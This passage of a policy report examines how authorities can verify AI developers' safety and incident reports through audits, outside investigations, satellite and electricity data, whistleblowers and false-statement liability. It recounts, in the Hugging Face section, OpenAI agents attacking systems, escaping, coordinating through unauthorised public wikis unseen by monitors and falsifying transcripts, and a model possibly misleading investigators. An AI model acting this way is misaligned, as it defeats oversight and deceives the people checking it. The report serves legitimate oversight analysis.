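If only the company receives the results, it can commission several reviews and publish the best. A careless company with a one-in-three chance of passing any single review has about a 70% chance of passing at least one of three. An authority can prevent this by requiring the company to register each review before it starts.

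### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these conflicts of interest comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they hire and pay themselves. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

The system had formal safeguards. An auditor could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it hardly used them.

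In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new rules for two years and left the rest under the existing ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

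Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors there. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, whereas 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. The auditors seem to have preferred results that were legal but not suspiciously good.

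Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly on plants under the new rules, so the change did not come from hiring better auditors.

The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall. They had the most to fear from an honest audit because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

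These results help quantify an auditor's honesty in the running example. Auditors reported only about 35% of the violations that the engineers' readings implied under the old rules, and about 86% under the new rules. Suppose an AI auditor has a 30% chance of finding a concealed incident, and reports it to the authority as often as the auditors in Gujarat reported violations.

| Auditor | Chance that the authority hears of the incident | Company reports if c = 1 (needs 12%) | If c = 0.5 (needs 21%) | If c = 0.1 (needs 57%) |
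|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and paid by the company | About 10% | No | No | No |
| Assigned at random and paid centrally | About 26% | Yes | Yes | No |

The same auditor can therefore make the difference between concealment and a report. But even the better system fails when the authority can expect to collect only a tenth of the fine.

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, because a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would achieve less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

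It is also easier to check a smokestack than an AI developer. An engineer can return a week later and take the same reading, and an AI evaluator can rerun a test on a model, but nobody can rerun a past incident. Random assignment under the new rules also did not clearly increase the share of plants that filed audits. About three in ten filed none in a given year, some because they had closed or believed they were exempt.

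### Proposed audits of frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for AI. Private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, would use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover the whole company, including the internal models that the reporting rules mostly leave out.

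The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access and scope | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides; mainly about particular systems | The best current practice; proposed as the baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements; risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
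| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across all relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, auditors might see a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divides up its computing power, and records of management decisions. They might also interview staff. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only part of the audit team would see it.

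The levels help an authority see what an audit hasn't established. If an authority suspects that a developer has falsified its records, as Ranbaxy did, the authority should not treat an AAL-2 audit as conclusive.

Brundage and colleagues also want audits to lapse when the facts behind them change, for example when a developer releases a new version of a model.

To protect independence, they propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. On payment, they call only for urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay. The Gujarat results justify going further. The AI Office could charge developers a levy and use it to pay auditors whom it assigns by lot. With about ten developers and few qualified auditors, the pool would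 be small and conflicts of interest common, but the developer would no longer be the auditor's customer.

Foreign authorities should also check who would get the audit results. The public would see summaries, while company boards and "in some cases" regulators would get the full report. If those regulators are only in the developer's home country, audits could widen the gap between what Washington and Brussels know.

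### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The METR and Redwood Research investigation is the most thorough outside check of an AI incident so far. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the investigation's terms unusually openly, so readers can see where OpenAI's influence mattered.

OpenAI chose the investigators and set the dates they could examine. Two people from METR and one from Redwood agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate, covering which models were involved, what they did and why. The investigators took no fee, but they needed OpenAI's models to read the enormous transcripts and used about $400,000 of free credits to run those models. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and interviewed nine of its researchers. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had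 to ask for data.

OpenAI supplied the transcripts of its agents' activity in batches.

| Time at OpenAI | Transcripts available | Share of relevant activity covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

The investigators measured the gaps themselves. They had a nearly complete copy of the messages the agents had sent each other, so they sampled messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack in the second period, but they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages in the third.

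The original plan was a single two-day visit. If the investigation had ended there, its report would have rested on less than a third of the evidence, a portion OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That was a natural way to start, but it could easily have missed what the agents did before and between the obvious steps of the attack.

On 3 August the investigators offered OpenAI a choice between a fuller set of data and a quicker report that admitted the gaps, and the company chose the quicker report. OpenAI deserves some credit for then repeating their completeness check with a larger sample, confirming that most of the activity was missing and inviting them back. A company determined to hide something would probably have published the first version. Still, the investigators got the evidence because OpenAI agreed to provide it, and a less cooperative developer could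 have refused.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 in the public version, and they paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

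One of OpenAI's redactions matters for the AI Act's exemption for research models, because it removes some of the context about how the company trained and used the main model. The investigators could report OpenAI's statement that it never meant to release the model, but they could not confirm it. The agreed questions also did not cover whether the model had helped to produce others that customers use. The Commission should ask for the redacted passage, since an attestation without it can't support the exemption.

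METR acknowledges a more subtle influence, its investigators' worry that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups want to stay on good terms with a company because their access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". The investigators' admission makes this criticism hard to dismiss, though a group that admits such a pressure is probably resisting it better than one that doesn't.

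Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the exercise to investigating a plane crash with the wreckage destroyed and only days to read the logs. He is right about the time, but the comparison is less fair about the evidence, because the investigators eventually saw most of it.

A further weakness was that the investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The agents had also falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. An authority that commissions a similar investigation should require the results to be checked with a different developer's model.

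The outside report added to what OpenAI published. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's account left out the instructions it had given the agents. The investigators described them in general terms: OpenAI told each agent to use one particular method and warned that the agent would fail if it used another.

But the investigators did not check OpenAI's account of its own conduct. They did not see its report before publication, and the terms of their investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response, planned fixes and anything after 13 July. So OpenAI's statement that it first saw models escaping in late May is still only a self-report. The two documents were published on the same day, so a reader could easily think one had confirmed the other.

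The investigators could not have found the wiki in the data they had. Almost all their transcripts dated from 7 July or later and came from a cybersecurity test. The wiki agents had been active earlier, on a task that Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes as some sort of web research benchmark. METR had previously recommended that such investigations ask whether an incident is part of a broader pattern, but that was not among the seven questions.

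According to a footnote, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but the footnote does not mention the wiki. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* describes a pattern in which OpenAI publishes categories of risk but withholds instances, and the footnote fits that pattern. An official who read the footnote in August could have asked OpenAI for a list of every such board.

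METR said in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were not audits, because it had no right or duty to disclose what it found. By 2026 it could publish far more. But a foreign authority should still treat the Hugging Face report as good evidence about one week of the agents' behaviour, and as almost no evidence about whether OpenAI had told outsiders everything.

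### Inspecting the auditors

Even financial auditors, who have the professional standards and long experience that AI auditors lack, need checking. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including foreign firms. For years the Chinese authorities refused to give it full access to auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, so American investors had to rely on audits of Chinese companies that the PCAOB could not properly check.

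In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The Act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign government's position prevents the board from fully inspecting auditors, according to the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. If it does, companies that use those auditors must disclose this in their annual reports, according to the SEC. If the obstruction continues, they eventually face a ban on trading in their shares.

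The PCAOB ruled against China in December 2021. According to the National Law Review, it signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities the following August and carried out inspections from September to November. TMTPost reports that the board chose which firms to inspect without consulting the Chinese government, saw complete audit files and could interview everyone involved. The board withdrew its ruling in December 2022.

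PCAOB (2022) credits the Act for this "unprecedented access". The PCAOB has an interest in praising its own powers, but the timing supports its claim: after years of refusal, China agreed within nine months of the ruling. The Act threatened Chinese companies with the loss of American investors, which gave their government a reason to change its mind. Fining the auditors could not have done that, because they were not free to hand over the files.

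In the first inspections, PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they examined at KPMG Huazhen, in mainland China, and in three of four at PwC in Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its work. It doesn't mean the company's accounts were false, and eight audits are too few to estimate how common the problem was. According to CNN (2023), the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, called the rates unacceptable but "not unexpected" for a first inspection. KPMG Huazhen said it had taken steps to fix the problems.

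Access also allowed the board to penalize firms. In November 2023 it fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the board revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over its audits of three companies, including Luckin Coffee. The board has also found misconduct outside China. Its record fine, $25 million in April 2024, went to KPMG's Dutch firm, where staff had cheated on training exams.

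Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Foreign authorities would need a right to inspect its work, or at least to read the audit files. Otherwise they would have to trust audits they could not check, as American investors did before 2022. The EU could follow the American approach and refuse to rely on an audit if the developer's home government blocks access to the files. Excluding the developer altogether would be harder because users may depend on its products, just as drug shortages weaken import bans.

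### Whose word a foreign authority can accept

Private auditors don't represent any government, which can make their findings easier for other countries to accept. But if the developer hired the auditor, a foreign authority has little reason to trust a favourable result. Professional licensing helps only if a licensing body can revoke an auditor's licence, and no body yet has that power over AI auditors.

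The government AI institute in a developer's home country may see more of the developer's work than any other third party. For American companies this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which can work alongside agencies that handle classified findings. But the institute's government may want the country's AI companies to succeed abroad, and it can decide what the institute tells foreigners. A foreign authority should therefore believe the Center more readily when it criticises an American model than when it clears one.

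The UK AI Security Institute is a useful intermediate choice for the EU. It has strong technical staff and no large national developer to protect. It has also disclosed some bad news, publishing an incident report about agents' unsanctioned behaviour during its own cybersecurity tests. But developers could withdraw its access, and Britain's intelligence ties with the United States may limit what the institute can share. China would have little reason to trust its assessment of an American model.

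A government or international body can most easily believe a checker it chose itself, but this is also the kind of checker that developers find hardest to accept. If 20 governments each appointed one, a developer would face 20 overlapping audits.

The authorities could instead agree on a shared list of auditors. For each audit they might propose five, let the developer strike out two, and choose one of the remaining three at random. Each authority would keep the right to have its own experts repeat part of the work, as the engineers did for a fifth of the readings in Gujarat. The FDA's acceptance of European inspection reports shows that regulators can share this kind of work, although building the necessary trust took years.

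### Proofs that reveal no secrets

Some narrow claims may not need a trusted auditor. Suppose a developer wants to show that the model its customers use is the same one that an outside evaluator tested. It can publish a digital fingerprint of the tested model. Some processors contain a secret key, which they can use to sign a statement of which software they are running. If the signed statement from the developer's servers contains the same fingerprint, an authority can confirm the match without seeing the model.

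This is called hardware attestation, and cloud companies already sell it, including on AI chips. It is less secure when the party under suspicion owns the machine. Researchers with physical access to processors have used fairly cheap equipment to extract the keys that sign these statements, and could then forge the statements. A developer with its own data centre has the same access, so the authority would also want seals, cameras or occasional visits.

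A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a tamper-resistant chip. It lets a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data that went into it. In principle, a developer could prove that a model with a given fingerprint had scored 62% on an agreed test, while keeping the model secret.

These proofs are still too slow for frontier models. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At that speed, 10,000 proofs would take more than 100 days on one machine, and frontier models are much larger. Faster methods and random sampling will help, but in late 2026 proofs of this kind are mainly a research technique, while hardware attestation is ready for limited use.

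Neither method can show that a company has reported everything, and the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 create another problem. Many hardware attestations use older kinds of digital signature, and Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said which algorithms are affected. If someone learns to forge a signature, old records that depend on it lose much of their value as evidence. Developers should therefore use the newer post-quantum standards to sign any records they want authorities to trust in a few years.

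## Checking reports against independent data

An authority with no inspectors or auditors inside a developer can still compare the developer's report with data from other sources. How much it learns depends on whether the developer could have influenced that data.

A source's agreement with a company's report may tell an authority little if the source gets its information from that company. Suppose the authority thinks there is an 80% chance that the report is true. It consults a source that would agree with a true report 95% of the time and with a false one 30% of the time. If the source agrees, the chance that the report is true rises to 0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 93%. But if the source gets its information from the company, it might agree with a false report 90% of the time, and its agreement would then raise the chance only to about 81%.

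Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If the independent source contradicts the report, the chance that the report is true falls from 80% to about 22%. If the first source agreed, a second independent source that also agreed would raise the chance from 93% to about 98%, but two sources that rely on the same company filing should count as one.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on American roads while portable equipment measured their exhaust. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the tests, expecting to show that diesel cars could meet strict American limits. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. But both Volkswagens passed the standard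 test in a California laboratory, because their software detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on.

The results became public in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and that December it began recalling almost 500,000 American cars to update their software. California's air regulator tested the cars again and found that they still emitted too much. Volkswagen admitted to the cheating software in September 2015, after American regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until it properly explained the excess emissions. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

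The researchers could do this because they didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars. But Volkswagen made its admission only 16 months after publication, and only because it was threatened with losing the American market. The European Commission's researchers had found in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but European authorities still didn't uncover the software. Independent data is of little use to an authority that doesn't press the company to explain it.

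### Sulphur dioxide from Chinese power plants

Coal power plants in China had to meet tighter limits on sulphur dioxide from July 2014. Monitors in their chimneys automatically sent hourly readings to a public website, but the plants ran the monitors. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared these readings with measurements from a NASA satellite.

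The satellite measured all the sulphur dioxide in an area, so the researchers needed plants without many others nearby. They started with 256 plants in four provinces and kept 35 that each accounted for at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres. They then estimated how much each measure fell after the deadline, allowing for the season, the weather and differences between plants.

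| Region | New limit (previously 400 mg/m³) | Fall in plants' readings | Fall in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted regions | 200 mg/m³ | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| Heavily polluted "key" regions | 50 mg/m³ | 51% | About zero |

These percentages are approximations from a logarithmic model, and the 51% is closer to an actual fall of 40%. In the less polluted regions, the satellite readings broadly supported the plants' own readings. When the researchers kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, the falls in the two sets of readings were almost identical, at about 27%. The readings diverged in the key regions, where the new limit was hardest to meet.

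Karplus and colleagues tested some innocent explanations. Emissions from other nearby factories had not risen, and leaving out the winter heating season made little difference. Plants in key regions also tended to report much better compliance after a few weeks of missing data, which is suspicious. But a plant could have produced the same pattern by shifting work to boilers that had no monitor, in which case every reading would be correct but the plant's report would be incomplete.

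The evidence from the key regions is fairly thin, with 190 monthly observations from a handful of plants. The satellite estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real fall of perhaps 17%, but it does rule out the fall the plants reported. Plants that couldn't comply also had a good reason to falsify their data, because the penalty for doing so was then lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit.

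### What outsiders can measure about AI

An AI regulator has several sources of this kind, but each can contradict only some of a developer's claims.

| Source | Claim it can contradict | Main source of error | Who can obtain it abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and customs records | How many chips a company has | Smuggling and rented computing power | Customs agencies, for their own country's trade; market analysts |
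| Satellite images and building permits | How large a data centre is and when it opened | Misidentified equipment | Almost anyone |
| Electricity data | How heavily a data centre is running | Other uses of the same supply | Mainly the host country's government and grid operators |
| Tests of public models | What a model can do or will refuse to do | A different version, or a model that recognises the test | Anyone whom the developer allows to use the model |
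| Third parties' server logs | When an incident happened and what it affected | Wrongly identifying who caused it | The victims and the authorities where they are based |
| Staff who report wrongdoing | Almost anything inside the company | Informants who are mistaken or saw only part of the work | Any authority that staff trust |

Chip records are less useful to a European authority than they sound, because a chip that goes from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Texas never passes through European customs. The records also miss rented computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and acquires, but not of how much computing power it rents from cloud companies. If those companies track the figure, they don't publish it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore proposes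 requiring cloud providers to identify their customers, as banks do.

Electricity data may improve. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey on 27 November 2026 of data centres that use at least one megawatt, with about 1,400 respondents. Data centres would still be reporting on themselves, but officials could check their answers against utilities' meter readings. A foreign authority would gain little if the agency published only national totals.

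Error is easiest to measure in tests of public models. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. An outsider who makes 200 such requests should get about two answers. If the outsider gets 12, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, and the developer has to show that its own test used different requests or another version of the model. But an outsider can't run this test on a model the developer keeps for internal use.

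For incidents, victims' server logs are probably the best source. Hugging Face could date the attack on its systems without OpenAI's help, and its records would have contradicted a false date in OpenAI's report, but it couldn't identify the attacker. Outsiders also found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki without the company's help, so evidence from outside the developer can reveal incidents that nobody has reported. An authority should ask victims for their logs quickly, before the logs are deleted.

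### Estimating the size of a data centre

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes estimates of the power and computing capacity of large AI data centres. By late November 2026 it covered 96 of them, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its data covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, so the list can't show that a company has no other sites.

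AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment shows roughly how much power it can use. Epoch counts the cooling units in satellite images and estimates the capacity of each from its type and the size and number of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch then works out how much power the computers can use. To get the number of chips, it infers their type from estimates of which chips the owner has, then divides the power by what each chip and its supporting equipment need.

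Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 500 MW, the true value is probably between about 360 and 700 MW. It can make larger mistakes when it misidentifies equipment. It once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building because it had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside.

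Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, shows how well the method can work. In January 2026 Musk claimed that the site had reached 1 GW. Epoch found only 350 MW of cooling, too little to run the advertised 550,000 chips even in winter, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The gap is well outside Epoch's usual error. Epoch expected the site to reach 1 GW by May, which proved slightly optimistic.

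| Date in 2026 | Epoch's estimate of power for computing |
|---|---|
| 13 January | 239 MW |
| 6 April | 490 MW |
| 15 June | 946 MW |

These figures, from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, are not fully independent of the company. Epoch took the size of each group of chips partly from a filing SpaceX made to sell shares, then checked it against the cooling and power equipment. This check adds independent evidence, because the June images showed enough cooling for about 850 MW. But an authority that compared Epoch's final figure with the same filing would partly be comparing the filing with itself.

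An authority also can't tell from the images who is using the chips. Colossus 2 serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as SpaceXAI, and Epoch AI acknowledges that such arrangements are often secret.

The estimates also don't help much with the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations of training compute. Colossus 2 has as much computing capacity as about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. If a single training run could use all of it at 40% of its theoretical speed, the run would cross the threshold in little more than three hours. That is less than half a percent of the site's monthly capacity, far smaller than Epoch's margin of error of about 40%. So the Commission could use such figures to decide which companies to ask for an Article 52 notice, but not to prove that one is missing.

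Satellite images are most useful where a government blocks other sources. China bans giving data to foreign authorities, but satellites can still photograph sites there. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power for computing. Epoch used blurred fan blades, water vapour and parked cars to judge which buildings were running. Its estimate of the site's computing capacity, about 7% of Colossus 2's, is less certain because it depends on assumptions about which chips Huawei installed and how full the racks are.

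Foreign authorities can do this work themselves. The EU's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images detailed enough to show land clearing and new buildings, and companies sell sharper ones. Interpreting the images takes more skill than obtaining them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch has published its methodology but not detailed instructions for analysing the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its competing model to companies.

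### Overlapping layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for combining these sources. It examines how countries could verify each other's compliance with AI rules, even if one of them was determined to cheat. The plan covers large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips used for several months.

They divide the problem into declared and undeclared uses of computing power. For declared uses, an authority has to confirm that a company trained its models as it said and that the models got the reported test results. For undeclared uses, it has to account for all the computing time at known data centres and check that there are no hidden ones. This resembles the difference between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete.

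Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually do the whole job without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but cheating remains possible |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs new hardware and analysis methods |
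| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work adds up to the total | Needs sensors, secure enclosures and better models |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Nearly ready |
| Interviews | Officials question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence through informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Already in use, but hard for others to verify |

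They expect that a determined country could get around the first three layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. They treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a state can disguise a building or spread its chips over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly conclude that most methods need years of research. They prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centres, since few companies make the chips. Inspectors could start counting chips at once, but only if the host country let them in.

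Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers and staff interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues' view seems safer for a secret government project, but Scher and Thiergart's may be closer to the truth for commercial developers, because a company has less power over its employees than a government does.

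The case for several layers depends on their being independent. Suppose each has a 20% chance of revealing a concealed incident. Three independent layers would reveal it about 49% of the time, and all six about 74%. In the running example, if the authority can expect to collect only a tenth of the fine, the company reports only when the chance of detection is at least 57%, so three layers would not be enough. The three that are nearly ready also aren't fully independent. If a company makes its staff afraid to talk, whistleblowing and interviews fail together, leaving only the 20% chance from national intelligence.

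Both reports are about agreements between states. An authority that only wants to check a company's incident report needs less than they describe, but it also needs different information. The amount of computing a company does reveals very little about what its safety tests found, and nothing about whether its managers chose to hide the results. If a company ran a dangerous-capability test and deleted the result, its power use would look the same as if it had kept the result. Sensors on every chip might eventually show that a test took place, but the authority would still have to ask the people who were there why nobody reported the result.

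### Staff who report wrongdoing

The AI Office launched a whistleblower channel in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider can use it, in any EU language. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, informants can attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. Officials can rarely check an anonymous tip without asking for details. Ranbaxy's whistleblower was useful partly because he kept answering the FDA's questions. The channel for businesses that build on a developer's model is not anonymous, according to the Commission. Some of these businesses may fear losing access to the model if they report the developer.

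Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has explicitly protected people who report violations of the AI Act. An employer may not dismiss or demote them for it, and must prove that any action against them had another cause. Koivula and Koch explain in their overview of the directive that this protection depends on the working relationship, not on citizenship. An engineer in San Francisco is covered under an EU employment contract but not under a Californian one, which is what engineers at American developers usually have. It is also unclear whether the directive covers risks from models that a company uses only internally.

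American law fills little of this gap. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees and, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* notes, bars agreements that would stop them from making reports under the act. But the act covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company, not to EU authorities. A federal bill would protect AI workers who report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer, but it was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says American insiders who use the EU's channel may qualify for SEC whistleblower protection but need a lawyer to determine whether they do.

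Confidentiality agreements add to the risk. They typically cover anything an employee learns at work that isn't public, including test results and incident logs. Until 2024 OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped these terms after the press reported them. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, argues that such agreements discourage staff from talking even to the American government.

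US trade-secret law lets people disclose secrets in confidence to federal, state or local officials to report a suspected crime or other violation, but it doesn't mention foreign officials. The EU directive allows whistleblowers to reveal trade secrets when this is necessary to expose a violation and in the public interest, but an American court doesn't have to accept that as a defence. The directive also leaves lawyers' confidential communications protected and excludes some national security matters.

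An example with invented figures shows how much better protection for whistleblowers could matter. Suppose 40 employees know about a concealed incident, and each has a 0.25% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 10%, which is too low to make the company in our running example report the incident itself, even if the authority can collect the whole fine. If better protection raised each employee's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report would be about 33%, and the company would report the incident even if the authority could expect to collect only half the fine. Companies can respond by telling fewer employees, although a very small team would find it hard to investigate a serious incident.

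The AI Office can't stop an employer in California from dismissing someone, so its main way to protect informants there is to keep their names secret. It should be careful with documents that only a few people have seen, because quoting one in a request to the company may reveal who supplied it. It could instead use an informant's tip to choose which logs to request, and ask for several unrelated ones at the same time to hide which ones the tip concerned.

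Under the Code of Practice, one sign of a healthy company is already that it doesn't retaliate against staff who warn the authorities. The Commission could ask signatories to go further and promise all their staff in writing, wherever they work, that the company won't enforce a confidentiality agreement against anyone who reports a suspected violation to the AI Office. A developer that refused would at least have to explain why.

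## Liability for false or misleading statements

An authority usually can't fine a company just because its report was wrong, even when a whistleblower or a victim's logs contradict it. Most false-statement laws have four elements. The company must have said something, or kept silent when it had a duty to speak. The statement must have been false, or misleading because of what it left out. The fact must have been material, meaning it could matter to the recipient's decision. And the company must have been at fault, because it knew the truth or was careless about finding out.

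### Three sentences from a model report

Suppose a developer's agents twice reached the internet without permission during tests in April. The developer then sends the AI Office a model report, which might describe the tests in any of these ways.

| Sentence in the report | Problem | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "The model never reached the internet without permission during testing." | False | Liable, if the fact is material and the company knew or should have known it |
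| "The model did not reach the internet without permission in our March tests." | True, but it suggests that the other tests went equally well | Liable, if the authority can show that the omission misleads |
| "We use robust containment measures and monitor our models closely." | Says nothing that anyone can check | Probably not liable |

The logs are enough to disprove the flat denial. The company might reply that the person who wrote it didn't know what happened in April. That is a defence against a charge of lying, but a weak one against negligence if the writer didn't ask the team that ran the tests.

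The argument over the sentence about March would be about how a reader understands it. The company will struggle to defend the sentence if it appears alone under a heading such as "Results of containment tests", but has a better case if the report also lists the April tests as "under review". The company's lawyers could defend "robust" by saying that two escapes in many thousands of runs is a good record.

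The company might escape liability even for the flat denial if the false statement was not material. If the agents only downloaded a routine software update, the company could argue that no officials would have acted differently had they known the truth.

A company that sends no report makes no false or misleading statement, so the authority has to prove that the company had a duty to report. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not break the main American rule against misleading investors, although a half-truth can. The AI Office would face a similar problem with the RubyGems incident, where OpenAI's duty to report was unclear.

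### The EU rule

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider the provider's commitments under the Code of Practice when it sets the fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

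Article 101 covers information that is "incorrect, incomplete or misleading", and doesn't say that the error must be material. Because incomplete information is covered, officials can make vague answers risky for companies by asking precise questions. For example, if the office asks how many times a model reached the internet without permission, and the company answers that it uses robust containment measures, the answer is plainly incomplete, even though it isn't false.

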